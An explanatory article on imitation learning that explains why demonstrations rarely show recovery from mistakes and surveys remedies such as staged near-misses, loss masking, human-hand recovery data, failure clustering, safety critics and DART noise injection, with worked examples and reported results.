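# Teaching AI systems to recover by deliberately staging near-misses

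## Why demonstrations leave out recovery

Imitation learning trains an AI system by example. A demonstrator (a person, a program or a stronger model) performs a task while a computer records each situation and the action the demonstrator chose. The system being trained, called the learner, then adjusts until it chooses the same actions in the same situations. Engineers use this method to teach cars to steer and robot arms to pack boxes. Language models acquire much of their ability in a closely related way, by predicting the next word of text that people have written.

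A well-known weakness of learning from demonstrations is that skilled demonstrators make few mistakes, so their recordings show little about how to recover from one. A learner may then have nothing to imitate after it makes a mistake of its own. One remedy is to deliberately stage near-misses, situations close to failure from which success or safety is still reachable, and record the recovery as well. Whether this is worth the effort depends first on how much the missing recoveries harm the learner's performance, and the theory on that question has changed in the last few years.

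### From a small drift to an unfamiliar road

The learner acquires a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps an observation such as a camera image to an action such as a steering angle. One complete run of a policy is a rollout. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats learning a policy as ordinary curve-fitting. As Santana (2025) describes it in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, the demonstrator produces pairs (s, a), each a state and the action taken there, and training looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the average loss ℓ(a, f(s, θ)), where f(s, θ) is the policy's output in state s. For a steering angle, the loss can be the squared distance between the two angles. For a choice among a few distinct actions, it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's choice.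 The average covers only the states that the demonstrator visited, so the formula does not account for the states that the learner will visit.

In lane-keeping, an hour's recording of a good driver holds many thousands of pairs of camera views and steering angles, nearly all showing a centred car and an almost straight wheel. None shows the driver easing the car back after two wheels have reached the line. A network trained on this recording is slightly off, as any fitted function is, so when it steers, the car drifts a little to the left. The camera then shows a view that hardly occurs in the recording, so the network extrapolates from centred views and may well keep the wheel almost straight. The car drifts further, the view becomes even less like those in the recording, and the network's output has even less to do with anything the driver did.

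Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets when it acts for itself. Compounding error is the process by which a small mistake leads to unfamiliar situations, and so to further mistakes. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the driving case as a feedback loop, in which the learner's actions produce its next inputs. As a result, a policy that leaves the road can still have very low error on demonstrations held back from training, which is the usual check on a trained network. Recordings of a more skilful driver make the problem worse, in a sense, because they cover a narrower strip of the lane.

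### What one mistake costs

A short calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the learner errs with probability 0.01 at each of them. Suppose also that it never recovers: after its first error, every remaining step counts as failure. Step t is then a failed step if an error has happened at or before t, which has probability 1 − 0.99^t. Adding this up over the 100 steps gives 100 − 99 × (1 − 0.99^100), or about 37 steps in failure on average. A learner that errs just as often but gets back within one step spends about 100 × 0.01 = 1 step in failure.

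The figure of 37 steps in failure is an average over very different rollouts. About 37% of rollouts contain no error (0.99^100 is 0.366), while the rest spend an average of about 59 of their 100 steps in failure. The gap between the two learners also widens as the task gets longer, which is easiest to see when errors are rare.

| Chance of error per step | Steps in the task | Average failed steps, no recovery | Average failed steps, recovery within one step |
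|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 114 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

In the lower two rows, doubling the length of the task doubles the failures of the learner that recovers and nearly quadruples those of the learner that does not. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) established a general bound for behaviour cloning that grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it as follows. Let each step have a loss between 0 and 1, let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert in the states the expert visits. Then the policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. For the 100-step example the bound is 100, which is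 no tighter than assuming that every step might fail, but in some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

Ross and his co-authors also proved a bound of uTε, which is linear in the length, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can get back on course in a few steps, u is small however long the task is, and with u = 1 the bound in the example is again a single failed step. When there is no way back, u can be as large as T and the bound returns to T²ε. A car that has gone through the guardrail cannot get back on course, and no number of recovery examples would help it. Such examples are useful only where the demonstrator could recover, which is why a near-miss has to stop short of failure.

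The second condition is that the learner must have learned what the demonstrator would do at the edge of the lane. The ε in the linear bound is the learner's rate of disagreement in the states it reaches itself, and those include the edge. Even if the demonstrator could recover from there, a recording of centred driving does not show the learner how. Ross and colleagues dealt with this by running the learner and asking the expert to label the states it reached, an idea that later grew into human takeovers.

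### Whether length has to hurt

The quadratic bound became the standard reason for distrusting plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the bound is too pessimistic for an important class of problems. It takes ε as given, but ε depends on the amount of data, and longer demonstrations contain more data.

The argument is roughly as follows. If the policy uses the same parameters at every step, each step of each demonstration teaches it something about all the others. Then n demonstrations of T steps amount to nT examples, and ε should shrink roughly as 1/(nT). Substituting this into T²ε gives T/n, which is linear in the length. If the reward for a whole run is also capped, say at one point for finishing the task, a ruined run can lose only that point. The chance of any mistake during the run is at most about Tε, or 1/n, which does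 not depend on the length.

The actual theorem requires training with log-loss (−ln p), the standard loss for language models. Its bound does not depend on the length of the task when the total reward is capped, and grows linearly with length when reward comes at every step. The clean form of the result also assumes that the learner's family of policies can represent the demonstrator's, that parameters are shared across steps, and that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state. The first assumption seems the hardest to meet with human demonstrators, who react to things that a camera does not pick up. Foster and colleagues also describe settings in which further interaction with the expert still helps.

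The guarantee works by making a first mistake unlikely. It doesn't help the learner after one, so a cloned policy can satisfy the theorem and still fail to recover on the rare occasions when it strays. This may be fine for someone who cares about average performance, but it is less reassuring for someone who cares about the one run in a thousand that fails.

The result has another limit when actions are continuous. Both the quadratic bound and the newer one depend on how often the learner chooses exactly the same action as the demonstrator. That makes sense for a move in chess or a word in a sentence, but a steering angle is a real number, and a learner that outputs 2.31 degrees where the driver chose 2.30 has failed to match. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which n examples reduce the learner's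 typical distance from the expert to about 1/n, while the probability of an exact match stays at zero. Such a learner counts as wrong at every step, so neither bound gives a useful guarantee.

The error can instead grow much faster than quadratically. A one-dimensional example, adapted from theirs, captures most of the idea. Let x be the distance from the desired path and u the control, and let the next position be 1.5x + u in one possible world and −1.5x + u in another. The expert is always exactly on the path, with x = 0 and u = 0, so recordings from the two worlds are identical. Suppose the learner is at x = 0.01. The response u = −1.5x removes the error in one step in the first world, but in the second it turns x into −3x, and after ten such steps the error has grown almost 60,000-fold. Doing nothing lets the error grow by half at every step in both worlds. Any other response proportional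 to x leaves at least one world in which the error grows at least that fast. The expert knows which world it is in and could recover easily, but it never leaves the path, so the recordings don't show how.

In one dimension, a clever learner can still avoid this exponential growth in error, for instance by remembering how its last action moved it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always avoid it when there are enough dimensions, and the number required grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, T. For any algorithm, there is some problem in the family they construct on which the error during a rollout is at least proportional to 2^T times the error on the expert's data, up to a fixed ceiling. At twenty steps, 2^T is about a million.

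This result also depends on strong assumptions. The system must be unstable, so that small deviations grow unless something corrects them. The learner must have no model of the system's dynamics and must learn only from undisturbed expert runs, without practising or querying the expert. The result describes the worst case over a constructed family of systems, and a particular car or robot arm may not belong to that family.

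For systems in which disturbances die away by themselves, the same authors prove that the error can still grow exponentially, by at least 5% a step, but only for policies that are smooth, have no memory and add the same kind of randomness everywhere. More elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this growth. In an experiment on a system built for the purpose, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data kept falling during training while its rollouts got worse. Random control commands ended up doing better than every policy that had learned from the expert.

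The most relevant solution here is to use expert runs that are spread out enough around the usual path to show what the expert does when slightly off it. Plain behaviour cloning then works, and its error grows only in proportion to the length of the run. The expert must be able to steady the system, but the system need not be stable by itself. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add noise to the expert's actions when the system is unstable, because no algorithm can succeed in that case on undisturbed expert runs.

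So the optimistic and pessimistic theorems are compatible. A model that picks from a list of moves or words, and that can represent its demonstrator well, may need only enough demonstrations, even for long tasks. A machine that balances, grips or steers may need recoveries in its training data, and more clean data may never make up for their absence. On theory alone, the case for adding recovery examples is much stronger for robots than for text.

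### How rare recovery is in practice

Unlike the flawless experts in the theorems, real demonstrators fumble, drop things and try again, and some of that ends up in the data. *RaC* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a large and widely used dataset of robot arms handling objects, and found at least one recovery in 3.68% of the episodes and at least one correction in 16.58%.

Recovery and correction differ in where the actions leave the robot. Suppose a rollout has gone wrong at step t and a person takes control. The person's actions form a recovery segment if they bring the robot to the kind of state that full demonstrations pass through before step t, and a correction segment if they bring it to the kind that demonstrations reach only after step t. For example, when a robot is hanging up a shirt and the hanger has missed the collar, backing the hanger off to where it was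 a moment earlier is recovery, and getting it into the collar is correction. Recovery alone gets no closer to a hung shirt and may undo some progress. In lane-keeping the two are nearly the same, since a car that is back in the centre of the lane is also moving along its route again.

The distinction matters because recovery may be easier to learn. Hu and colleagues argue that a step can usually start from many positions but finish in only a few, so backing off takes less precision than finishing the step. A policy that can back off can also try again. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 94% of the time. That assumption of independence is optimistic, because whatever caused the first attempt to fail may well cause the second to fail too.

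The DROID figures come from a small part of one dataset, and the paper does not explain how recoveries were identified, so the figures deserve some caution. They also count every episode with at least one recovery, so recovery presumably takes up an even smaller share of recorded time. Even if the figures are off by several percentage points, recovery would still be rare in data of this kind.

Hu and colleagues point to earlier work in which more than 5,000 human demonstrations of hanging a shirt produced a success rate of roughly 75%, and they blame the cleanness of the data. One task cannot establish that the rarity of recoveries in demonstrations is what holds robots back, since a policy can plateau for other reasons. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, still list recovery among the fundamental challenges for robots, and note that a failed attempt can leave a robot in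 a state from which its original plan cannot continue.

If ordinary demonstrations don't show recovery, the examples have to come from another source. A demonstrator could deliberately cause a failure and then fix it, but Hu and colleagues doubt that this works well, because a learner's mistakes depend on the learner, and the failures that people invent may not resemble them. Alternatively, a computer could disturb the demonstrator's controls, a person could wait for the learner to go wrong and then take over, or a simulator could produce hazards that nobody would arrange on a real road. Who or what should make the mistakes, and how, is still an open question.

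## Causing a failure by hand and then fixing it

The most direct way to get recovery examples is for the demonstrator to make a mistake on purpose and then correct it. The earliest known proposal to do this came from Dean Pomerleau, who was teaching a van to follow roads at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. He decided against it, but his reasons are still a good guide to where the method can work.

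### The swerving driver

Pomerleau's system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), was a small neural network that received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and chose among 30 steering directions. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau explained that a person drove along a training road at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while a program repeatedly adjusted the network to match the driver's steering. He saw that a driver who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there.

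Pomerleau first considered having the driver swerve off centre during training and then steer back, as he describes in his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992). But the network would learn to copy the swerve as well as the return, unless someone switched learning off while the van was leaving the centre and on again for the way back. Pomerleau thought this was possible but wanted to avoid so much manual work. The driver would also have to swerve in many different circumstances before the network learned anything general, which would be slow, and dangerous in traffic. Pomerleau instead shifted and rotated the camera images in software so that the van appeared to be off centre.

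Switching learning on and off is now a minor problem, because a computer can do it after the drive. How long a staged failure takes and how dangerous it is depend on the task. A robot arm can deliberately miss a T-shirt and try again a few seconds later without harming anyone, but a van needs an empty road to deliberately cross into the next lane. Tabletop robots are therefore a much better setting for staging failures than public roads.

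### Copying only the way back

Masking is the general form of switching learning off. The recording keeps every step, but the steps that led into the bad state don't count in training. Let mₜ be 1 if the learner should copy step t and 0 if it should not. Training then minimises

L(θ) = Σ mₜ ℓ(aₜ, f(sₜ, θ)) / Σ mₜ,

which is the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss averaged over only the steps marked 1. An invented swerve shows where the marks go.

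| Step | Where the car is | What the driver does | mₜ | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Centred, pointing straight ahead | Holds the wheel straight | 1 | Copied |
| 2 | Centred, pointing straight ahead | Steers left on purpose | 0 | Context only |
| 3 | 0.3 m left of centre, pointing left | Keeps steering left | 0 | Context only |
| 4 | 0.8 m left of centre, pointing left | Steers right | 1 | Copied |
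| 5 | 1.0 m left of centre, pointing straight ahead | Keeps steering right | 1 | Copied |
| 6 | 0.5 m left of centre, pointing right | Steers left to straighten up | 1 | Copied |
| 7 | Centred, pointing straight ahead | Holds the wheel straight | 1 | Copied |

"Context only" means that the policy may receive these steps as input but is never trained to reproduce them. If the policy receives only the current image, steps 2 and 3 play no part in training. If it receives the last four images, its input at step 4 includes the whole swerve, and it can learn that a car drifting left like this needs to turn right.

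Without the mask, step 2 would label an ordinary view with a left turn. If one centred view in 20 had such a label, a policy trained with log-loss would learn to give a left turn a probability of about 5% whenever the car was centred. Step 3 would probably do more harm. It would give an example of steering further left when the car is already left of centre and pointing left, where the learner needs to steer right, and few other recordings show the car in that position to outweigh the example.

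If the boundary between steps 3 and 4 comes even one time step too late, the learner misses the first turn of the wheel back, which may be the most urgent part of the recovery, and if it comes too early, the learner copies some of the swerve. The driver can mark the boundary with a button, or someone can find it in the recording afterwards. Finding it is easier when the learner makes the mistake and a person takes over, as in the method of Hu and colleagues. Their program records who is in control at each time step and, if there was a takeover, keeps only the person's steps. Someone can also put the car or the objects in the failed position before recording starts, which leaves nothing to mask.

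### Weighting actions by their results

With masking, a model learns either to copy a step or to ignore it. *Visual Backtracking Teleoperation* (Brandfonbrener, Tu and colleagues, 2022) instead varies how strongly the model copies each step, without anyone having to mark which steps were mistakes. Operators remotely controlled a robot arm to pick up a T-shirt, and in every recording they failed, recovered and then succeeded. An operator first missed the shirt with the gripper and began to lift, then opened the gripper and moved back towards the shirt, and finally grasped it and lifted it off the table.

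The learning method was offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed recordings and uses a reward as well as the demonstrator's actions. The last step of a successful episode earned 1 point, and every other step earned −0.01. A program uses these rewards to estimate V(s), the total reward to expect from state s, and Q(s, a), the total to expect after taking action a in that state. The behaviour-cloning loss then weights each recorded action by exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so an action that leads to better results than usual for its state counts for more. A scale factor, omitted here, sets how steep the weighting is.

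Suppose one grasp succeeds at the first attempt and takes 20 steps, while another takes 40 because the gripper missed and had to go back. Without discounting later rewards, the quick episode scores 1 − 0.19 = 0.81 points and the slow one 0.61. Closing the gripper beside the shirt therefore has a lower Q than closing it on the shirt, and should get less weight. Opening the gripper after a miss should get more weight than continuing to lift it empty. Every episode in this dataset ends in success, so a miss lowers the score only by adding steps.

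The method depends on accurate estimates of Q and V. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that these estimates need failures in the data, much as a program that sorts pictures into two classes needs examples of both. Value estimates learned from successes alone did not identify failures in recordings held back from training. If the added failures come from separate sessions, the network can learn from irrelevant differences between the scenes. For example, if a pen lay on the table during the failed attempts, the network could learn that pens predict failure. Recording the failure and the success in the same episode keeps the shirt, the lighting and the clutter nearly the same in both, so the gripper's position relative to the shirt is one of the few differences left to learn from.

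Each training set contained an hour of robot data, or about 10,000 steps. Offline reinforcement learning on the fail-and-recover recordings produced a policy that succeeded 79% of the time, against 66% for behaviour cloning on an hour of clean successes. The operators spent part of their hour failing, so they presumably recorded fewer complete grasps, which makes the result more impressive. However, the two policies differed in learning method as well as data, so the staged failures may not account for all 13 percentage points. The experiment also covered only one task, with one blue T-shirt.

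### Starting from the failure

Staging failures on a robot is slow because the operator has to cause each failure, check that it is useful, correct it by remote control and reset the scene. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduced this work by having people stage most of the failures with their own hands while a camera recorded from their viewpoint. A person would arrange the objects as if an attempt had gone wrong, record a short recovery and move on to the next arrangement. The recoveries recorded on the robot also began at the failure, so none of the recordings showed what led up to it.

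The experiment covered four tabletop tasks: inserting a cup brush, sweeping a table, placing a round disk and stacking cubes. For each task, every policy learned from 50 successful robot demonstrations, and most also received extra data. Ge and colleagues tested each policy from ordinary starting positions and from failed ones, running 20 rollouts per task in each condition. A rollout from a failed position counted as a success only if the robot completed the task.

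| Data added to 50 robot successes | Success from ordinary starts | Success from failed starts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot recoveries and 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot recoveries and 300 human recoveries, mixed directly | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data, with the full EgoRecovery method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

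The policies trained only on successes completed none of their 80 rollouts from failed positions, even with 300 extra human successes. Adding 50 robot recoveries raised the success rate to 52.5%. When the 300 human recoveries were the only recovery data, the rate was just 8.8%. A human hand moves and touches things differently from a gripper, so a video of a hand realigning a brush doesn't show which commands would make the gripper do the same.

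The full method tries to learn from the human recordings only what a hand and a gripper have in common. One part of the network uses four numbers to estimate how much correcting movement remains and how it is spread over the next moments, but not its direction. Another part, the gate, estimates the probability that the robot needs to recover. Both parts learn from human and robot recordings, but the network learns which commands to send only from robot recordings. When Ge and colleagues forced the gate to stay open, success fell from 80.0% to 70.0% on ordinary starts and from 85.0% to 70.0% on failed starts. Recovery behaviour can apparently interfere with normal work if it isn't limited to situations that need it.

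Each average in the table comes from 80 rollouts, which is enough to establish the difference between 0% and 52.5%. The difference in recovery rate between the full method and direct mixing is less certain. If the rollouts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 76% to 91% for the full method and 61% to 80% for direct mixing, so they overlap slightly.

The experiment also shows fairly precisely how long it takes to collect recoveries. Operators recorded about 49 robot recoveries an hour, including the time for staging, resetting and discarded attempts, compared with 62 ordinary robot demonstrations, so staging a failure added about a quarter to the time per recording. People recorded about 517 recoveries an hour with their own hands. At these rates, 50 robot recoveries and 300 human ones take about an hour and 35 minutes per task. Spending the same time on robot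 recoveries alone would give about 80 of them, and a policy trained on that number reached 60.0% from failed starts. Pomerleau's worry about time therefore no longer seems decisive for objects on a table.

The robot still needs some recoveries of its own. With only 20 robot recoveries, the full method reached 75.0% even when Ge and colleagues doubled the human recoveries to 600.

All of these recovery rates are for the same kinds of failure as those in the robot's recovery data. Ge and colleagues placed the objects in new positions for the tests, so a cube that was slightly off the stack in training might be off by a different amount. The 85.0% is therefore a success rate for known kinds of failure in known tasks, and they say that their findings do not extend to qualitatively new recovery skills.

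### Whether invented failures resemble real ones

Hu and colleagues object that invented failures may not resemble the learner's own, but they did not test this directly. They compared human takeovers with ordinary demonstrations and an earlier takeover method, not with failures that operators acted out.

ALVINN once failed in a way that a demonstrator would hardly think of. Pomerleau trained one network in one direction along a poorly defined dirt road, with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side when the van went the other way. The network had learned to steer mainly by the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. Pomerleau found the cause only by examining what the network's internal units responded to. If a driver had staged a hundred swerves in the original direction, the ditch would probably still have been on the right in every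 view.

The benefit of staging failures depends on what share of the policy's own failures are of the kinds the demonstrator staged. Suppose a policy fails in 40% of its rollouts and, after training, recovers from 85% of failures of the staged kinds. If those kinds account for all of its failures, the failure rate falls to 0.40 × 0.15, or 6%. If they account for only half, it falls to 0.40 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.85), or 23%, and further practice on the same kinds could lower it to 20% at best.

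The best available evidence comes from rollouts that begin normally, because any mistake in them is the learner's own. In the EgoRecovery experiment, adding 50 staged robot recoveries raised the success rate in these rollouts from 37.5% to 56.3%. That gain is hard to explain if staged failures have nothing in common with real ones. But the added recoveries also doubled the number of robot demonstrations, and more data of any kind may improve a policy. Adding 300 human successes, which contain no staged failures, raised the rate to 45.0%. The T-shirt experiment supports the same conclusion, but it is similarly unclear how much of its gain came from the failures.

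There are also reasons to expect staged failures to carry over in part. Simchowitz and colleagues proved a positive result for unstable systems that requires expert runs spread around the usual path, but the deviations need not be ones the learner would have produced. Some failures are also easy to guess. Almost any policy that picks up T-shirts will sometimes close its gripper on nothing. Hu and colleagues' objection is probably stronger for long tasks such as hanging a shirt, where the state at each stage depends on how the policy handled earlier stages, and for mistakes like ALVINN's that come from a peculiarity of the network. The objection is a good reason not to rely on invented failures alone, but the experiments so far do not support dismissing them.

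### Recreating failures the learner has made

A compromise is to let the learner fail first, study its failures and then set up the most useful ones again for the demonstrator. *DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) presents a procedure for this. It addresses a weakness of methods that ask for help whenever a warning signal goes off. If a policy has one very common fault and several rare ones, these methods may use up all the available demonstrations on the common fault.

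Each round begins with a batch of practice rollouts. For each one that fails, a program marks the start of the trouble as the first step at which a measure of the policy's error rises above a threshold and stays there for a set number of steps. It describes that step by the main object's position and orientation, the gripper's distance from the object, and how far the episode had progressed. It then groups failures with similar descriptions. After lowering the priority of groups that resemble ones it has dealt with before, it picks the group with the most severe errors from among the largest.

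A language model then proposes where the next demonstration should start. It can restore a failed episode at the marked moment for the demonstrator to continue from. It can also propose what Khanal and colleagues call a bridging placement, a new starting position built from several related failures. For instance, if a gripper failed with an object at two nearby places, a demonstration from somewhere between them might help with both. The new position need not have occurred in any episode. Before the demonstrator starts, a program checks that the robot can reach the proposed position, that a valid path leads from it and that the policy can't already succeed from there.

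Khanal and colleagues tested the procedure on five simulated tasks, each once with images as input and once with exact positions, for ten settings in total. The policies started with success rates of 43% to 67%, and each method could request 20 demonstrations. DISEIL had the highest average success rate in nine settings and tied for the highest in the tenth. Its lead over the best alternative averaged 2.8 percentage points. The largest lead was on a small grid-navigation task, where DISEIL reached 92.4% and the best alternative reached 86.8%. In the three settings where Khanal and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, the lead was widest with the fewest, which makes sense, because a method with plenty of demonstrations will eventually cover the rare faults.

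The demonstrations DISEIL requested also seem to have contained more that was new to the policy. In the eight settings with simulated robots, the policy's average error on a demonstration before training on it was between 2.6 and 3.6 with DISEIL, and between 1.4 and 2.0 with the competing method that uses the same warning signal. When Khanal and colleagues removed parts of the procedure one at a time, most of the benefit appeared to come from grouping the failures and choosing among the groups, and less from the language models. They tried this in only three of the ten settings and consider the result preliminary.

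A gain of 2.8 points is modest, and the conditions were favourable. The simulator could restore a failed episode exactly and supplied the precise object positions that the grouping relies on. On a real table, somebody would have to measure the failed scene and rebuild it. Most of the demonstrators were also programs, which don't get tired or find one starting position more awkward than another. All the competing methods also learned from the policy's actual failures, so the experiment shows some benefit from choosing carefully among real failures but doesn't measure how much worse invented ones would have been.

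### Failures that show where danger begins

A failure can be useful even without a recovery after it. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) used examples of failures to teach a robot which situations are dangerous, and let it learn by trial and error how to return to safety. They were working on reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and learns from the rewards. A robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge may knock it over many times, and each time someone has to clean up before learning can continue.

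The failures here are violations of a constraint, such as hitting a wall or toppling an object. From examples of them, a program trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of taking action a in state s. Let c be 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1. The critic learns to satisfy

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

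where s′ and a′ are the next state and action and E is the average over what might happen. An episode ends at the first violation. With γ = 1, the risk is simply the probability of a violation at some point in the future. With a smaller γ, distant violations count for less. If γ is 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen in six steps gives a risk of 0.9⁶, or 0.53, and one that is seven steps away gives 0.48.

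The robot has a task policy, which learns to do the job and proposes an action at each step, and a recovery policy, which learns to minimise risk. If the critic estimates that the risk of the proposed action is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. With a threshold of 0.5 in the example above, the recovery policy would take control six steps before the collision. The critic learns from actual violations to recognise the near-misses that come before them.

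In the paper's illustration, a simulated maze, the initial examples are a few controlled demonstrations of hitting the walls. Thananjeyan and colleagues also allow for unsafe behaviour from the robot's earlier attempts at other tasks, in which case nobody has to cause a violation on purpose. No policy has to copy these recordings, so they don't need to be masked or to include any successes.

Contrived failures are less of a concern here, because a wall is in the same place whether a person or the robot drives into it. They are still a concern because the risk in a given state depends on what the robot will do next, and a precise policy can safely pass closer to a wall than an imprecise one. The program therefore keeps updating the critic and the recovery policy as the robot gains its own experience.

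Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods for safe reinforcement learning. Its trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in six simulated settings, and 3 times better on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles. Because those figures are for the whole system, some of the improvement may come from its separate policies for the task and for safety rather than from the early examples of violations. The method also needs real violations to learn from, and a demonstrator can supply those only where they do little damage.

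## Disturbing the demonstrator's controls

A program can also introduce the mistakes by adding small random disturbances to the demonstrator's commands, a method called noise injection. The demonstrator keeps ending up slightly off course and has to steer back, so a single run can contain dozens of small recoveries without anyone having to plan or stage failures.

At each time step, the demonstrator looks at the situation and commands an action. The program adds a disturbance and sends the sum to the robot, which ends up somewhere the demonstrator did not intend. At the next step, the demonstrator reacts to the new situation. The recording labels each situation with the action the demonstrator commanded, not the disturbed action the robot carried out. If a driver holds the steering wheel straight while the program turns the front wheels two degrees to the left, the label is "straight". A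 moment later, the label is the driver's steering response to the drift.

Noise injection therefore doesn't need masking, because the wrong part of the action comes from the program and the recording leaves it out.

### One disturbance in one dimension

Let x be the deviation from the desired path, u the control, and x′ = 1.2x + u the deviation at the next step. With no control, a deviation grows by 20% at every step. The expert uses u = −0.7x, which halves it at every step. An undisturbed expert that starts at x = 0 stays there, so every recorded pair is x = 0, u = 0, no matter how many runs are recorded. A learner that always outputs 0 fits these data perfectly, but when it is in control, a deviation of 0.01 grows to 0.01 × 1.2²⁵, or about 0.95, in 25 steps.

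A single disturbance of 0.1 does change it.

| Step | Position x | Expert's command (the label) | Disturbance | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.07 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.035 | 0 | 0.025 |

If the learner fits a response proportional to x, it can find the expert's rule from step 2 alone. An approximate rule also works. With u = −kx, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − k, so the deviation shrinks for any k between 0.2 and 2.2.

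The size of the disturbance affects how accurately the learner estimates k. Suppose its output is off by 0.01 at the disturbed position. After a disturbance of 0.1, its estimate of k is off by 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, which is harmless. After a disturbance of 0.01, the estimate is off by 1, so it could be −0.3, and the deviation would then grow by half at every step.

If the label were the disturbed action, step 1 would teach the learner to output 0.1 when it is exactly on the path. Disturbances in opposite directions would eventually cancel out, but the learner would need many more runs.

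### Matching the noise to the learner's errors

When there are several controls, someone has to choose the direction of the disturbances as well as their size. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) proposed DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), which matches both to the learner's own errors, so that the demonstrator recovers from the kinds of deviation the learner will cause. This partly answers the objection that invented failures may not resemble real ones.

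Nobody knows a learner's errors before it has trained, so DART works in rounds. The demonstrator records some runs, the learner trains on them, and a program compares the learner's output with the demonstrator's at each recorded state. Let dₜ be the difference at step t, as a column of numbers with one entry per control, and let T be the number of steps. The program computes the matrix

M = (1/T) E[Σ dₜdₜᵀ],

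where the sum runs over the steps and E is the average over runs. The diagonal entries of M are the average squared errors on each control, and the other entries show which errors tend to occur together. In the next round, the disturbances come from a Gaussian distribution with covariance

αM / (T tr M),

where tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries. This scaling makes the expected total squared disturbance in a run equal to α, which is a guess at the total squared error of the finished learner.

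Suppose a run has 100 steps and the average squared error is 0.04 for steering and 0.01 for speed. Then tr M is 0.05 and the measured total is 5. The engineer may expect the learner to do worse in its own rollouts than on the demonstrator's data, and so set α to 15. DART then triples both variances, giving standard deviations of about 0.35 for steering and 0.17 for speed.

Laskey and colleagues also prove that Gaussian noise lowers an upper bound on covariate shift. Without noise, the bound is infinite, because an expert that always does the same thing in the same state never takes the learner's slightly different actions. Any Gaussian noise that spreads in every direction makes the bound finite, so the proof gives no reason to prefer DART's noise to any other of this kind.

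Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated walking and running bodies (Walker, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid), with a trained neural network as the demonstrator. DART performed as well as DAgger, Ross and colleagues' method of running the learner and having the expert label the states it reached. Plain behaviour cloning did worse on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, DART took a third of DAgger's computing time. Its disturbances lowered the demonstrator's reward by 5% during data collection, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the demonstrator, a difference that could mean many falls on a physical robot.

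Noise of equal strength in every direction did badly in the same comparison, probably because of its size. Laskey and colleagues gave it a standard deviation of 1 on every control in every task. In another experiment, they drew the shape of the noise at random and varied its total size at least a thousandfold. At a well-chosen size, the random shapes did about as well as DART, but sizes far above or below it could make the errors much larger. The size of the noise seems to matter more than its direction, and in DART the size still depends on the guess α.

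For the physical test, four people with robotics experience taught a Toyota robot to push boxes and bottles aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each person recorded 10 undisturbed demonstrations and then 30 more under each condition, so the disturbances required no additional demonstrations. The average success rate was 49% without disturbances, 79% with α at three times the measured error, and 72% with α at six times. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the human demonstrators. If each person's policies had 20 test runs per condition, the seven-point gap between the two noise levels could easily be due to chance. The gap between 49% and 79% is much harder to explain by chance.

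The theory developed more slowly. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, compared the guarantees possible with and without noise. Let ε be the learner's typical error on the expert's data. Without noise, their upper bound on lost performance shrinks as ε^a, where a can be well below 1 if the system is not very smooth. If a is 0.5, ε must fall by a factor of 100 to cut this bound by a factor of 10. With noise, the bound shrinks in proportion to ε.

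However, this guarantee compares a learner whose actions are still noisy with a noisy expert, so it is of little use if the noise ruins the expert's performance. Maran and colleagues therefore added noise to nine simulated experts, trained with three methods on each of three tasks. In at least seven of the nine cases, performance did not fall much, even when the standard deviation of the noise came close to the largest action allowed. Their explanation is that independent disturbances with an average of zero do not build up over a run.

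### Whether the expert needs to see the learner's mistakes

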